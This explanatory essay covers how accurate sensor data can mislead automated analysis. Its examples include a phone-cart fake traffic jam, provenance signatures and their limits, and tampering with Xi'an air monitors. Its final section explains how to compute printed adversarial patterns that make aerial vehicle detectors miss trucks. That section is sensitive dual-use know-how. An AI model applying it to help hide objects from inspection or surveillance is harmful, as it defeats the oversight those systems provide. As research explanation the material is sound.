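# Misleading automated analysis with authentic sensor data

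## How can accurate readings lead a machine to a false conclusion?

Software now interprets much of the data that sensors collect. Programs count vehicles in satellite images, look for ships in radar images and estimate traffic from the movements of phones. Such a program can reach a false conclusion even when every sensor worked properly and nobody altered the readings. This can happen by chance, or someone can cause it by arranging what is in front of the sensor, by behaving differently at the times and places it covers, or by passing on only part of what it recorded. The problem matters most in remote sensing, the observation of the ground from satellites and aircraft, because the observer usually can't go to the site and check.

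In a simple case from Berlin, the artist Simon Weckert published a video in February 2020 of a handcart carrying 99 smartphones along empty streets. According to CTV News, the video showed the same streets gradually turning from green to red, the colour for congestion, on Google Maps. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports what Weckert later told a German newspaper. Each phone had its own SIM card and ran Maps navigation. The cart had to keep moving, often up and down the same street, because a stationary cart produced no jam. When a car that was also using Maps drove past, the street went back to normal on the map.

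The trick worked because the service uses data about phones to draw conclusions about cars. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) explains that phones with location switched on send in their speeds, which Google combines across thousands of phones into a picture of traffic. StatsChat's *Traffic congestion and data science* (2012) pointed out that GPS accuracy alone can't distinguish a phone in a car from one in a pedestrian's pocket, so speed has to help. But speed helps least in a jam, when cars move at walking pace. Every phone in the cart reported its true position and speed, but the service wrongly inferred from the slow phones that cars were moving slowly.

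The story rests largely on Weckert's word. Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) raised the possibility of a ruse, but also quoted a Google Maps engineer who thought the stunt possible. Google treated it as real, and joked that it could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but hadn't "quite cracked traveling by wagon". According to Android Authority's *One year, 99 phones* (2020), other people have since repeated the stunt, in one case with as few as 20 phones. Weckert kept the date secret to protect the borrowed accounts, so outsiders can't check his story against other traffic data for that day. The basic mechanism is credible, but only Weckert has reported details such as the effect of the passing car.

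### From scene to decision

Getting from a street to a driver's detour involves five stages: the scene, the sensor, the record, the automated analysis and the decision. Any stage can go wrong even if the one before it was sound. For example, a satellite photograph of a depot can accurately show a tarpaulin without revealing the truck under it.

A truck is parked under a tarpaulin at a depot. A camera measures the light coming off the tarpaulin, so its reading (the value or image that a sensor produces from what is in front of it) is accurate but doesn't show the truck. The reading becomes an authentic record, meaning that a real sensor took it and nobody altered it. Even a perfect record can be the only one from a week in which trucks came and went every night, and so miss that traffic. The automated analysis, the software that turns records into a conclusion, correctly finds nothing truck-shaped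 in the image. But its output is "no vehicle here", which is a claim about the depot, and that claim is false. Somebody then cancels an inspection, which is reasonable given the output but wrong because the truck is there.

A machine's decisions can also change the conditions it measures. Weckert told VICE that drivers diverted from his empty street could cause a real jam elsewhere.

### The formal picture

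A little notation makes the gap easier to locate. Let w be the state of the world and s the function by which a sensor turns it into a measurement. Then the reading is

y = s(w) + noise.

Let q(w) be the true answer to a question such as "Is there a truck in the depot?", and let f(y) be the answer the software computes from the reading y. The reading is accurate when y matches s(w) to within the sensor's specification. The conclusion is false when f(y) differs from q(w). The condition for accuracy does not involve q or f, so a fully accurate reading can still lead to a false conclusion.

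Accurate readings can lead a machine to a false conclusion for two reasons. First, two states of the world may produce the same reading, within the noise, but call for different answers. For example, a depot with a truck under a tarpaulin may look identical from above to a depot with crates under a tarpaulin. No software can get both right from that reading, so only a different measurement helps. Second, the readings may differ, but the software ignores the difference. The handcart of 99 phones that was mistaken for a traffic jam seems closer to this case. The phones were within arm's length of one another and moved in step up and down one street, which is unusual for traffic, and an analysis built to notice that could probably have caught it.

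Research on sensor security uses much the same notation to study the opposite problem, in which the sensor's readings may be false. *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) gives a vehicle's physical velocity and its sensed velocity separate variables, and models a compromised sensor by dropping the requirement that the two be equal. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (2016) assumes outright that the thing being measured is trustworthy. When authentic data is used to mislead, the measurement is accurate but the thing measured may have been staged.

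*Sensor Security* (Barua and Al Faruque, 2022) uses a pressure sensor in a room to distinguish injecting a false signal from changing the quantity being measured. The paper studies attacks of the first kind, such as beaming a signal into the sensor's diaphragm so that it responds to the real pressure plus something that isn't pressure. It sets aside the second kind, in which an attacker changes the room's actual pressure by switching the ventilation on and off. A sensor hardened against every injected signal would still register that change, as it should. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction. It defines a sensor's integrity as its measurement correctly reflecting the physical quantity, and it excludes physical objects designed to fool a model because they exploit no weakness in the sensor. By that definition, the sensors in the 99 phones kept their integrity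 throughout.

### Three levers

A single reading is a simplification. Real sensors sample the world at particular times and places, so the i-th reading is

yᵢ = s(w at time tᵢ and place pᵢ) + noise,

and the software receives some set R of the resulting records, from which it computes f(R). Someone who wants f(R) to differ from q(w) has to change something in this expression. Feeding the sensor a false signal, altering y after capture or inventing it outright gives fabricated data, the kind of tampering that provenance (evidence of where a record came from and whether it was changed) is meant to expose. Changing f means interfering with the software. If the attacker leaves all of these alone, three things remain.

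- The state of the world, w. Scene arrangement changes what is physically present so that an accurate reading leads to the wrong answer. A teenager puts pillows under the blanket before climbing out of the window.
- The match between w and the sampling points. Observation gaming means behaving differently at the times and places that sensors cover, while q asks about all the others too. A driver brakes for the speed camera and accelerates after it.
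- The set R. Record selection passes on only some authentic records. Somebody selling a flat posts unretouched photographs of every room except the one with the damp.

The three methods require different kinds of access. Scene arrangement requires control of the site and some idea of how the software will respond. Observation gaming requires knowledge of the sensors' coverage, but may not require any knowledge of the software. Record selection requires access to the data before it reaches the analyst. A company that runs a site, knows the inspection timetable and supplies its own camera footage could use all three.

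Weckert's cart was scene arrangement, since the phones were real and physically on the street. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes it from methods that give phones false satellite signals or replace them with emulated devices. *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015) describes an attack on the navigation app Waze in which forged device reports created the false congestion. The two maps might look alike to a driver, but checking individual reports would have revealed false data only in the Waze attack.

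### Hiding and decoying

Anyone using these methods wants to cause one of two errors. Hiding aims for a false negative, in which the analysis misses the truck that is there. Decoying aims for a false positive, in which the analysis reports something that isn't there, typically because somebody has placed a real object that the software mistakes for something else. Traffic maps are vulnerable to both errors. Besides the false jam, Raponi and colleagues describe the reverse, in which many devices report normal speeds on a congested road so that it appears clear.

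The two aims aren't equally easy to achieve in a given system. If Weckert's report about the passing car is right, one phone moving at normal speed outweighed 99 slow ones. That would be a sensible rule, because nobody can drive through a truly blocked road at speed. But it would also mean that a single passing car could undo a false jam, and that faking a clear road would be comparatively easy.

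For images, the usual tool is an object detector, and measuring an attack on one means knowing what it outputs. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, set out the standard procedure. The detector returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a confidence score. Boxes that score above a chosen threshold count as detections. To grade a detection, the tester compares its box with the true box around the object and divides the area the two share by the area they cover together, a ratio known as intersection over union. If the ratio passes a limit, typically 0.5, the detection is a true positive, and otherwise a false positive. Two fractions then sum up performance:

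precision = true positives / all detections

recall = true positives / all objects really present

Suppose ten trucks stand in a yard and the detector returns twelve boxes, eight of them on trucks. Precision is 8/12, or about 0.67, and recall is 8/10. If the owner hides two of the trucks that the detector had found, six of ten boxes are right and six of ten trucks are found, so both figures fall to 0.6. Hiding trucks in this way always lowers recall. If he instead sets out five decoys that fool the detector, precision drops to 8/17, about 0.47, but recall stays at 0.8 because decoys don't change how many real trucks are found.

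Lowering a detector's confidence threshold raises recall but reduces precision, as *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) explains. To hide a truck, an attacker only has to push its score below the threshold, not to zero, and a decoy only has to score above it. Raising the threshold to reject decoys therefore makes real trucks easier to hide, and lowering it has the opposite effect.

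Researchers mostly report a figure that covers all thresholds at once. They plot precision against recall as the threshold varies and take the area under the curve, which they call average precision (AP). The mean over several object classes is mAP. AP is convenient for comparing detectors but describes an attack only coarsely, because a fall in AP doesn't show whether the detector missed real objects or reported phantom ones, or what happened at the threshold an operator uses. False alarms also can't be compared with true negatives, which *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) notes are unavailable in object detection because nobody can list all the boxes a detector was right not to draw.

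Whether an attack counts as a success also depends on the overlap limit. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) tested detectors on images from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds a detailed picture from echoes collected along a flight path. Some detections that looked right failed the usual limit of 0.5, so the study also gave results at 0.25. An attack that only pushes a box off-centre can therefore count as a success in a results table, even though an analyst would still see the box roughly on the truck.

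### What the attacker knows

Attack results also depend on how much the attacker knows about f. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box tests show how a system holds up against the worst case, while NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical. White-box access is especially useful for computing an adversarial pattern, a printed or painted design meant to change a model's output. It is less clear how well attackers do without that access. *ColorFD* (2026) proposes a black-box method against detectors in remote sensing and says that black-box attacks on object detectors have received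 significantly less attention.

Weckert worked black-box. He had no access to Google's code, only a street whose colour he could watch on a screen.

### Deliberate manipulation and ordinary error

He also got a hint about three years before the interview, at a May Day demonstration in Berlin, when Google Maps showed an enormous traffic jam around him though there were no cars nearby. The demonstrators weren't trying to fool anyone, but their phones were close together and moving slowly, and the rule "slow phones mean slow cars" doesn't hold for a crowd on foot.

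In the notation, the crowd and the cart are the same event, in which y is accurate but f(y) differs from q(w). They differ in how w came about. The crowd formed by circumstance, whereas Weckert chose the cart because he expected the software to get it wrong. NIST includes this intent in its definition of an integrity violation, which it describes as "deliberate interference" that makes a system's predictions serve the adversary.

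An error rate measured on ordinary images can be far too low when someone is trying to fool the detector. Suppose a detector misses one truck in a hundred on such images, always because of a certain rare pattern of shadow. That rate is a fair forecast for trucks parked at random. But an owner who discovers the pattern can reproduce it over all his trucks, and the miss rate for his yard may approach 100%. The test didn't measure this risk because nobody had arranged the shadows in its images to fool the detector.

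A false conclusion does not prove that somebody planned it. A demonstration and a decoy may produce very similar records, so evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the records, such as from finding a cart full of phones.

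## How does this differ from fabricated data, and what does proof of origin settle?

Analysts can sometimes tell that images of the depot were altered, even if the images don't show why someone covered the truck. Fabrication creates a mismatch between the record and what a working sensor would have measured, and engineers have developed ways to detect that mismatch. An accurate reading of a staged scene doesn't contain one.

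### Kinds of fabrication

The most familiar fabrications are synthetic or edited images. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, the state-aligned Tehran Times posted a before-and-after image on X that it said showed destroyed American radar equipment at a base in Qatar. According to The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, researchers identified it as a 2025 Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain, altered with AI. One giveaway was a row of cars parked in identical positions in both versions. The picture still drew millions of views. The Google Earth image was an authentic record of the Bahrain base, and changing its pixels made it fabricated data.

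On 30 July 2026, Google Earth launched a tool for making such images. A user could zoom in on a place, type a description and receive a generated picture of it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda showed a fake Russian missile silo that he had placed next to a real one. Google withdrew the tool the next day, promising to bring it back with stronger guardrails. PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026) quotes Google's defence that the pictures never appeared in the main Google Earth view for other users, and that all of them carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that software can look for. The watermark worked on these images in BBC tests, but the BBC also found ways to make Google's Gemini call the fakes real. Finding such a watermark is good evidence that an image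 is synthetic, but its absence proves little, since other image generators may not add it.

An attacker can also alter a record on its way to the user. In *On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data*, Crosby and Brenning of Sandia National Laboratories in the US follow a satellite image along this path. Light passes through the optics to a detector, which turns it into a digital frame. The satellite processes the frame and sends it to a ground station, which processes it again before distribution. Crosby and Brenning consider the ground systems easier to break into than the satellite. Without further protection, the customer can't tell whether someone changed the image on the ground.

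False signals corrupt the reading itself. MITRE's *Sensor Data*, which mostly concerns spacecraft instruments, lists several ways to introduce them: electrical injection, light that blinds or dazzles a star tracker, magnetic interference, and forged data packets sent to the unit that gathers the readings. Even a small, steady bias can cause the control software to misestimate the spacecraft's state.

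### How a signed record works

The best-known standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification uses a photograph as its example.

1. The camera takes the picture and computes a hash, a short string of fixed length calculated from the image data. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, and finding another image with the same hash is infeasible in practice.
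2. The camera writes down some assertions, which are statements about the picture such as which camera took it. It lists these, together with the hash, in a document called a claim.
3. The camera signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
4. The camera packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the image file.
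5. If somebody later edits the picture in compatible software, the software adds a new signed manifest describing the edit and keeps the old one. The file then carries its own edit history.
6. The recipient's software, called a validator, checks the signature, looks up the signer's certificate against a list of trusted issuers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it matches.

In the notation used earlier, the camera takes a reading y, computes the hash h = H(y) and signs h together with the assertions a. The validator accepts a file y′ if H(y′) = h and the signature on h and a is valid. This check uses neither the true answer q(w) nor the software's answer f(y).

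Crosby and Brenning adapt the idea to satellites. Their design puts the key in separate, tamper-resistant hardware that signs each frame as soon as possible after the detector digitises it. That hardware has its own clock and motion sensor, so it doesn't need the satellite operator to supply the time and orientation. It also writes the hash of the previous image into each new one, so the chain has a gap if an operator leaves an image out of a continuous sequence.

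### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the data covered by the hash has not changed since signing, and that whoever signed it could use a particular private key. The certificate links that key to a named device, program or organisation.

Proof of origin doesn't prove that the assertions are accurate. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, say so plainly, although they work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA. The C2PA specification likewise excludes judgments about whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) also notes that verification can't establish that the scene itself is true.

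The word "authenticity" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. C2PA uses it for facts that software can verify as free from tampering. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, use it to mean that the content truthfully represents events, and say that C2PA was not designed to determine that. A photograph of the tarpaulin can be authentic in the first sense and still help convince someone that the depot is empty.

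Current systems don't always deliver even the narrower guarantee. In 2025 a photographer known as Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued in response. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that one Adobe validator still reported the signature as valid, while another company's validator reported it as invalid. They also replaced timestamps without detection and changed the GPS position on a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores the position in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. These are serious faults for remote sensing and inspections, where an image often matters only because it shows a certain place on a certain day. Better engineering could fix them, and Golaszewski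 and colleagues propose ways to do so.

Who controls the device also matters. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of an ordinary PC usually has administrator rights and can replace the program that writes the claims. Phones protect that program better. If a company signs its own inspection footage on its own computer, the party with a motive to cheat also controls the machine that signs the footage.

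A failed check doesn't prove fabrication either. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that recompressing an image invalidates the hash even if the picture looks the same. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from the Arizona Secretary of State's office that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Raw satellite images usually need geometric and brightness corrections before most customers can use them, and any correction after signing breaks the signature. Crosby and Brenning suggest making the corrections inside the trusted hardware or leaving them to the customer. The European Space Agency is trying a broader approach with *SITH*, a demonstration project that verifies data at each stage from provider to user and rates providers' trustworthiness.

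### Why an arranged scene passes

Suppose engineers fix all these faults and a satellite photographs the depot. The hardware records the correct time, position and viewing angle, and signs the frame. Nobody steals the key or alters the image. The customer's validator finds a matching hash, a valid signature, a trusted certificate and no edits. These results are all correct, but the image doesn't show the truck because it is still under the tarpaulin. The signature may even mislead the customer, if they take proof that the image is genuine as proof that the depot is empty.

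Crosby and Brenning list six things a user must be able to trust about an image: its time, location, orientation, origin, content and view. "View" means the sensor had a real and unobstructed sight of the scene, free from staging. They add that staging is a risk whenever the sensor's operator doesn't control the whole scene, "which is always the case in remote sensing".

Crosby and Brenning's remedy for "view" is to shine a coded light at the satellite from the ground and look for it in the signed image. If the code appears, the sensor was looking at that spot and nobody was feeding it an invented picture. But the light can't reveal what lies under a tarpaulin a few metres away. Crosby and Brenning give simple concealment little weight because it works only for small or portable objects. They also argue that an adversary rarely knows exactly when a satellite will take its picture, but this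 is a weak objection because a tarpaulin can stay in place all week.

### A test for sorting cases

Three questions sort most cases into fabricated data and authentic data that misleads.

1. Did anyone change the record after capture, or create it without a sensor?
2. Did something other than the quantity the sensor measures drive the reading?
3. Does the sampled spot, meaning the place and time of the reading, represent what the conclusion is about?

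If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the data is fabricated. Otherwise, the record is authentic, and the third question helps to locate the problem. If the sampled spot isn't representative, someone may have behaved differently there, treated only the area around the sensor, or withheld records from other places and times. If it is representative, the conclusion went beyond what the reading showed, as with the tarpaulin or the handcart of phones in Berlin.

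The questions apply to each act separately, because one scheme can combine several. In March 2026, for example, a satellite image circulated supposedly showing a strike on an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran. The image was AI-generated, with gibberish coordinates, so it was fabricated data about a decoy. An accurate photograph of a painted aircraft would have been an authentic record of a decoy.

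### Cotton in the air monitors

In early 2016, during a winter of heavy smog, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an tampered with air monitoring stations. Their performance reviews depended on the readings. One station, in Chang'an district, had just moved to a new site. Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reports that district officials who helped with the move secretly copied the station's key. They then put cotton padding into the air samplers, where it filtered out particles like a smog mask.

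According to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, did this 12 times between 5 February and 6 March, and three subordinates did it on 12 other occasions. The article gives a total of 28 but doesn't explain the other four.

The effect on the readings was crude. According to a case summary on the environmental-law portal InforMEA, the station's figure for PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) fell by 41% in three hours on the evening of 5 March, from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The next afternoon it jumped from 188 to 426 within an hour, while readings at the neighbouring stations barely changed. Staff at the national monitoring centre noticed the odd figures, but by then the station's hourly readings had been published live and used in national rankings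 of 74 cities.

In June 2017 a Xi'an court convicted five people of disrupting computer information systems by putting cotton in an air sampler at the Chang'an station, and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. The court reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of an automated system that processed and transmitted data. It also relied on a judicial interpretation under which interfering with sampling counts as disrupting such a system if it severely distorts the data.

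According to Caixin, the officials also used a password to alter data on computers connected to the ministry's servers, which is computer tampering in the everyday sense and fabrication by the first question. This is less well documented than the cotton, because InforMEA's summary mentions that Li memorised a password but doesn't describe anyone using it to change readings. The summary also says that two of the defendants deleted surveillance footage to hide what they had done. That is closer to record selection, because the remaining footage is unaltered.

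The cotton is harder to classify. Nobody changed those records after capture, so the classification depends on the second question, and the answer to that depends on what counts as the sensor. If the sensor is only the analyser behind the intake, it correctly measured the particles in the air that reached it. The fault then falls under the third question, because that air no longer represented the air outside. If the sensor is the whole station, the cotton interfered with the instrument and the readings were fabricated. The court treated the sampler as part of the system, which seems more sensible because a station meant to measure outside air isn't working properly when its intake is blocked.

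Local media reported that the environmental authority in Hanzhong, another city in the same province, sprayed water around its monitors to keep the dust down. This was scene arrangement under any definition of the sensor. If the spraying worked, the air at the intakes was cleaner, so the readings were accurate but unrepresentative of the city.

Signed readings would have helped with only part of the Xi'an scheme. If the station had signed each reading as it was taken, a later change made with the password would have invalidated the signature, provided the officials couldn't also use the signing key. But the station would have signed the cotton-filtered readings like any others. The comparison with neighbouring stations exposed those.

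### Photographed photographs, replays and projected light

Someone can also point a signing camera at a print or a screen. The camera measures the light that reaches it, and the new record is unaltered, so the first two answers are no. But the camera sampled only the print or screen, while the conclusion is about the place shown on it. The new picture is an authentic record of a photograph, even if that photograph is a fake. *Origin Lens* (2026) describes screen capture as an "analog hole" that bypasses cryptographic provenance. The signature correctly ties the new picture to the camera, even though the camera was never at the depot.

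Replayed footage can fall on either side of the line. Suppose a guard's monitor shows last Tuesday's quiet car park.

- If somebody has fed the old video into the connection behind the camera, the data is fabricated, because the camera's view isn't driving the picture. *Signing Right Away* (2025) warns that signing software on an untrusted device will sign an injected stream like any other.
- If somebody has changed the date on the old file, the data is again fabricated, provided the date counts as part of the record. It should, because a claim about tonight depends on it.
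- If somebody is playing the video on a screen in front of the camera, this is the photographed photograph again, and the record is authentic.
- If somebody has sent the file with its true date and merely described it as tonight's, the record is authentic too, and the lie is in the description.

A timestamp that nobody can replace would expose the last of these, but not the screen in front of the camera, because that recording was made tonight.

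Whether an attack with light counts as a false signal can depend on what a camera is supposed to measure. A projector that throws the image of a pedestrian onto a road changes how the road looks to both people and cameras. The camera accurately records light reflected from the road, so this is scene arrangement. One could argue that a camera also accurately records a beam aimed straight into its lens, but MITRE counts blinding or dazzling an optical sensor as a false signal. That makes more sense if a camera is supposed to measure light from the scene, because the beam floods the detector and hides the scene, than if it is supposed to measure whatever light enters the lens.

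The boundary between sensor and scene is therefore partly a matter of convention. The cotton changes category if the definition of the sensor includes the intake, and the beam changes category if the definition of the measured quantity is narrower. Heat patterns that corrupt a thermal camera's internal image processing are similarly hard to classify. The choice of definition matters for a court or an inspection agreement because a rule against falsifying data may not cover someone who waters the ground around a monitor.

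Whichever of these definitions is used, a signature only helps detect changes made after the device signs the data. An injected video, cotton in an intake and a tarpaulin over a truck all take effect before then, so signing doesn't help detect them. Crosby and Brenning propose moving the signing step closer to the detector, which would leave less room for injection but wouldn't help detect the tarpaulin.

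## How can a visible pattern make an image detector miss or invent an object?

A printed design on a truck's roof may cause an image detector to miss the truck. Unlike a tarpaulin, the design leaves enough information in the image to identify the truck, so a person still sees a truck with a garish square on top.

### Why image models are vulnerable

The detector is a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train it by showing it many labelled images and adjusting the numbers until its answers match the labels. They don't tell it what a truck looks like, so it comes to rely on whatever features predict the labels. A feature can be anything measurable in the image, from the outline of a cab to a faint regularity in the texture.

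Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that some of the most predictive features are ones people don't use, and that small changes to an image can reverse them. Let x be an image, c its correct label (+1 for "truck", −1 for "no truck") and φ(x) the value of a feature. With E for the average over images, the feature is

useful if E[c·φ(x)] > 0, and

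robust if E[the lowest c·φ(x + δ) that any allowed small change δ can produce] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a detector recognize an object in ordinary images, but a small change to the image can make the feature count against that object. Suppose a faint texture scores +0.2 on a typical truck image, and a change too small for people to notice can shift that score by 0.5. An attacker can then lower the score to −0.3, which turns the texture into evidence against a truck.

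Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that an existing model took it for another class, and relabelled it as that class. They then trained a new model on these images, which looked mislabelled to a person, and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the new model should have done no better than chance, 10%. It scored 63.3% when the wrong labels were random, though a little of that may have come from visible features. It scored 43.7% when every image of one class got the same wrong label. The second result is stronger evidence, because a model that had learned from the visible features would have been consistently wrong.

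This account also explains why a pattern computed for one model often works on another. Models trained separately on similar data tend to learn similar features. These features are better described as ones people don't use than as ones people can't see. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a machine would give to altered images. They did well above chance for most images.

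A rival explanation is that the altered images are unfamiliar. Training photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images, and training does little to determine how a network responds to the rest. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to a class such as "cat". They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network classified it as a cat with more than 90% confidence. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and by one standard measure the resulting "cats" varied in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small change to a photograph of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat.

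Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. This correlation may not be causal, because adversarial training (training on attacked images, a defence discussed later) could affect both properties separately. Salvatore and colleagues also used a simplified model where each region is an ellipsoid, and calculated that the expected squared distance from a random image to the region fell from about 500 to about 50 as the number of dimensions rose. This makes the proposed mechanism plausible, but real regions needn't be ellipsoids.

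Both explanations may be right for different images. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained four more copies of an attacked model from different random starting points. An altered image that also fools the copies probably exploits a feature of the data, while one that fools only the original exploits a blind spot in that model. Blind spots accounted for a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted changes were small, but larger changes mostly exploited features. Blind-spot attacks were also easier to undo, as slight flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts restored the correct label for about 86% of images designed to fool only one copy, but for under 5% of ordinary attack images.

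Each new camera position changes the image in similar ways, so a printed pattern probably has to exploit features the detector uses rather than its blind spots. However, Crawford and colleagues tested only small changes to image files.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another mechanism. A network can store more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. An attacker can then slightly change many unrelated features, and the overlaps add up to a large change in the one the attacker is targeting. In toy networks, reducing the overlap made attacks less effective, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and they had to estimate the overlap indirectly.

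Most of this research concerns tiny changes to whole images, whereas a two-metre square on a truck is a larger change to one area. The square may mislead a detector because few training images show anything like it, but features that models have in common better explain why the same square sometimes works on several of them.

### Computing the pattern

An attacker needs a design that works in whatever picture the sensor happens to take. A design computed for a single image often fails once the angle, distance or light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this with a method called expectation over transformation, which judges a design by its average effect over many simulated views. They stated it for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. For hiding an object from a detector, the attacker looks for the pattern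 P that makes this sum as small as possible:

E[C(v(P))] + a·N(P) + b·T(P)

Here v is a randomly chosen simulated view, v(P) is the image of the scene with the pattern in it, and C is the highest confidence the detector gives to the object. E is now the average over views. N is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, T is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring elements of the pattern, and a and b set the weight of each penalty. In the notation of the first section, the attacker controls part of the world w and uses v to imitate the sensor s.

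With white-box access, a program can calculate how making each element of the pattern slightly lighter or darker would change the confidence. It adjusts the whole pattern in the direction that lowers the sum, draws new views and repeats. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) used an objective of this form against the YOLOv3 detector. Its C was the highest "objectness" score, which expresses how likely a box is to contain any object.

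The method can work very well in simulation. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images to make a classifier assign each one a randomly chosen wrong class, then tested each image in 1,000 random views. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong answer in 96.4% of views. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the classifier usually labelled a rifle. They generally had to change an object's appearance more when the views were more varied.

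Designing a pattern to work across many views and vehicles also weakens it. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated two-metre decals on vehicle roofs, seen from a drone. One of their targets was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When they tested a separate decal on each of the 24 images it was computed for, the model missed all 24 vehicles and lost 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the decal. A single decal computed for all vehicles and views hid 14 of the 24, and the model lost only 6.5% of the pixels outside it. If an attacker computed a decal for one particular picture, its success in that picture is therefore little evidence that a reusable decal would work.

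Averaging can also favor a pattern that fails in one view over a pattern that works in all of them. Suppose one pattern lowers the detector's confidence to 0.1 in nine views but leaves it at 0.9 in the tenth, while another gives 0.4 in all ten. The averages are 0.18 and 0.4, so the method prefers the first pattern. But with a detection threshold of 0.5, the detector still finds the truck in one view with the first pattern and in none with the second. An observer with several images may need only one detection. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by searching for the worst views during the computation and giving them special attention.

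The same calculation can be reversed to invent an object, by raising the detector's confidence in something that isn't there. The turtle is an example for a classifier, and the noise images that Salvatore and colleagues' networks classified as cats show that a picture needn't resemble an object to be confidently mistaken for one. Shrestha and colleagues' simulations produced much weaker results for phantom vehicles. A decal computed to make the segmentation model mislabel every pixel hid no vehicles, and only raised the share of background labelled as vehicle from 0.2% to 0.7%.

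### Colours and smoothness

Researchers usually base the colour penalty on a generic list of printable colours. Shrestha and colleagues instead measured the colours one printer could produce by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The printed colours were on average about 46% less vivid than the ones requested. Restricting the computation to this duller range made the decal more effective against three of six standard segmentation models and less effective against two of four detectors. They tested the obvious explanations, such as the smaller number of colours, but none explained the results.

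Too much smoothing removes the details that fool the model, and Woo and Lee found that a moderate smoothness penalty worked best. Shrestha and colleagues combined several restrictions: no fine detail, smooth areas, a limited palette and a resemblance to an ordinary cargo design. With a 1.2-metre decal, one segmentation model missed 4.2% of vehicles without these restrictions and 0.1% with them. Limiting a pattern to printer colours is therefore a weak safeguard on its own, but a pattern that also has to look ordinary may lose most of its effect.

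### How much detail reaches the sensor

A camera averages the light from everything within one pixel, so it can't record details much smaller than that. Shrestha and colleagues' main decals had 256 pattern elements across 2.0 metres, and the computation assumed that each image pixel covered 0.056 metres of ground. The number of elements per pixel, measured along one side, is therefore

256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17.

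The decal has 65,536 elements but covers only about 36 by 36 pixels, or roughly 1,300 in all, so each pixel averages about 51 elements. A black-and-white checkerboard with squares one element wide would come out almost uniformly grey. For the camera to record separate light and dark stripes, each stripe has to be about a pixel wide, which is seven elements or 56 millimetres. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern during the computation so that the program doesn't rely on detail the camera will lose.

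Satellite images make this limit much stricter. If each pixel covers 0.3 metres, the same decal is less than seven pixels across, or about 44 pixels in total. Printing it with more elements wouldn't help. The attacker would need a larger pattern, but the roof limits its size.

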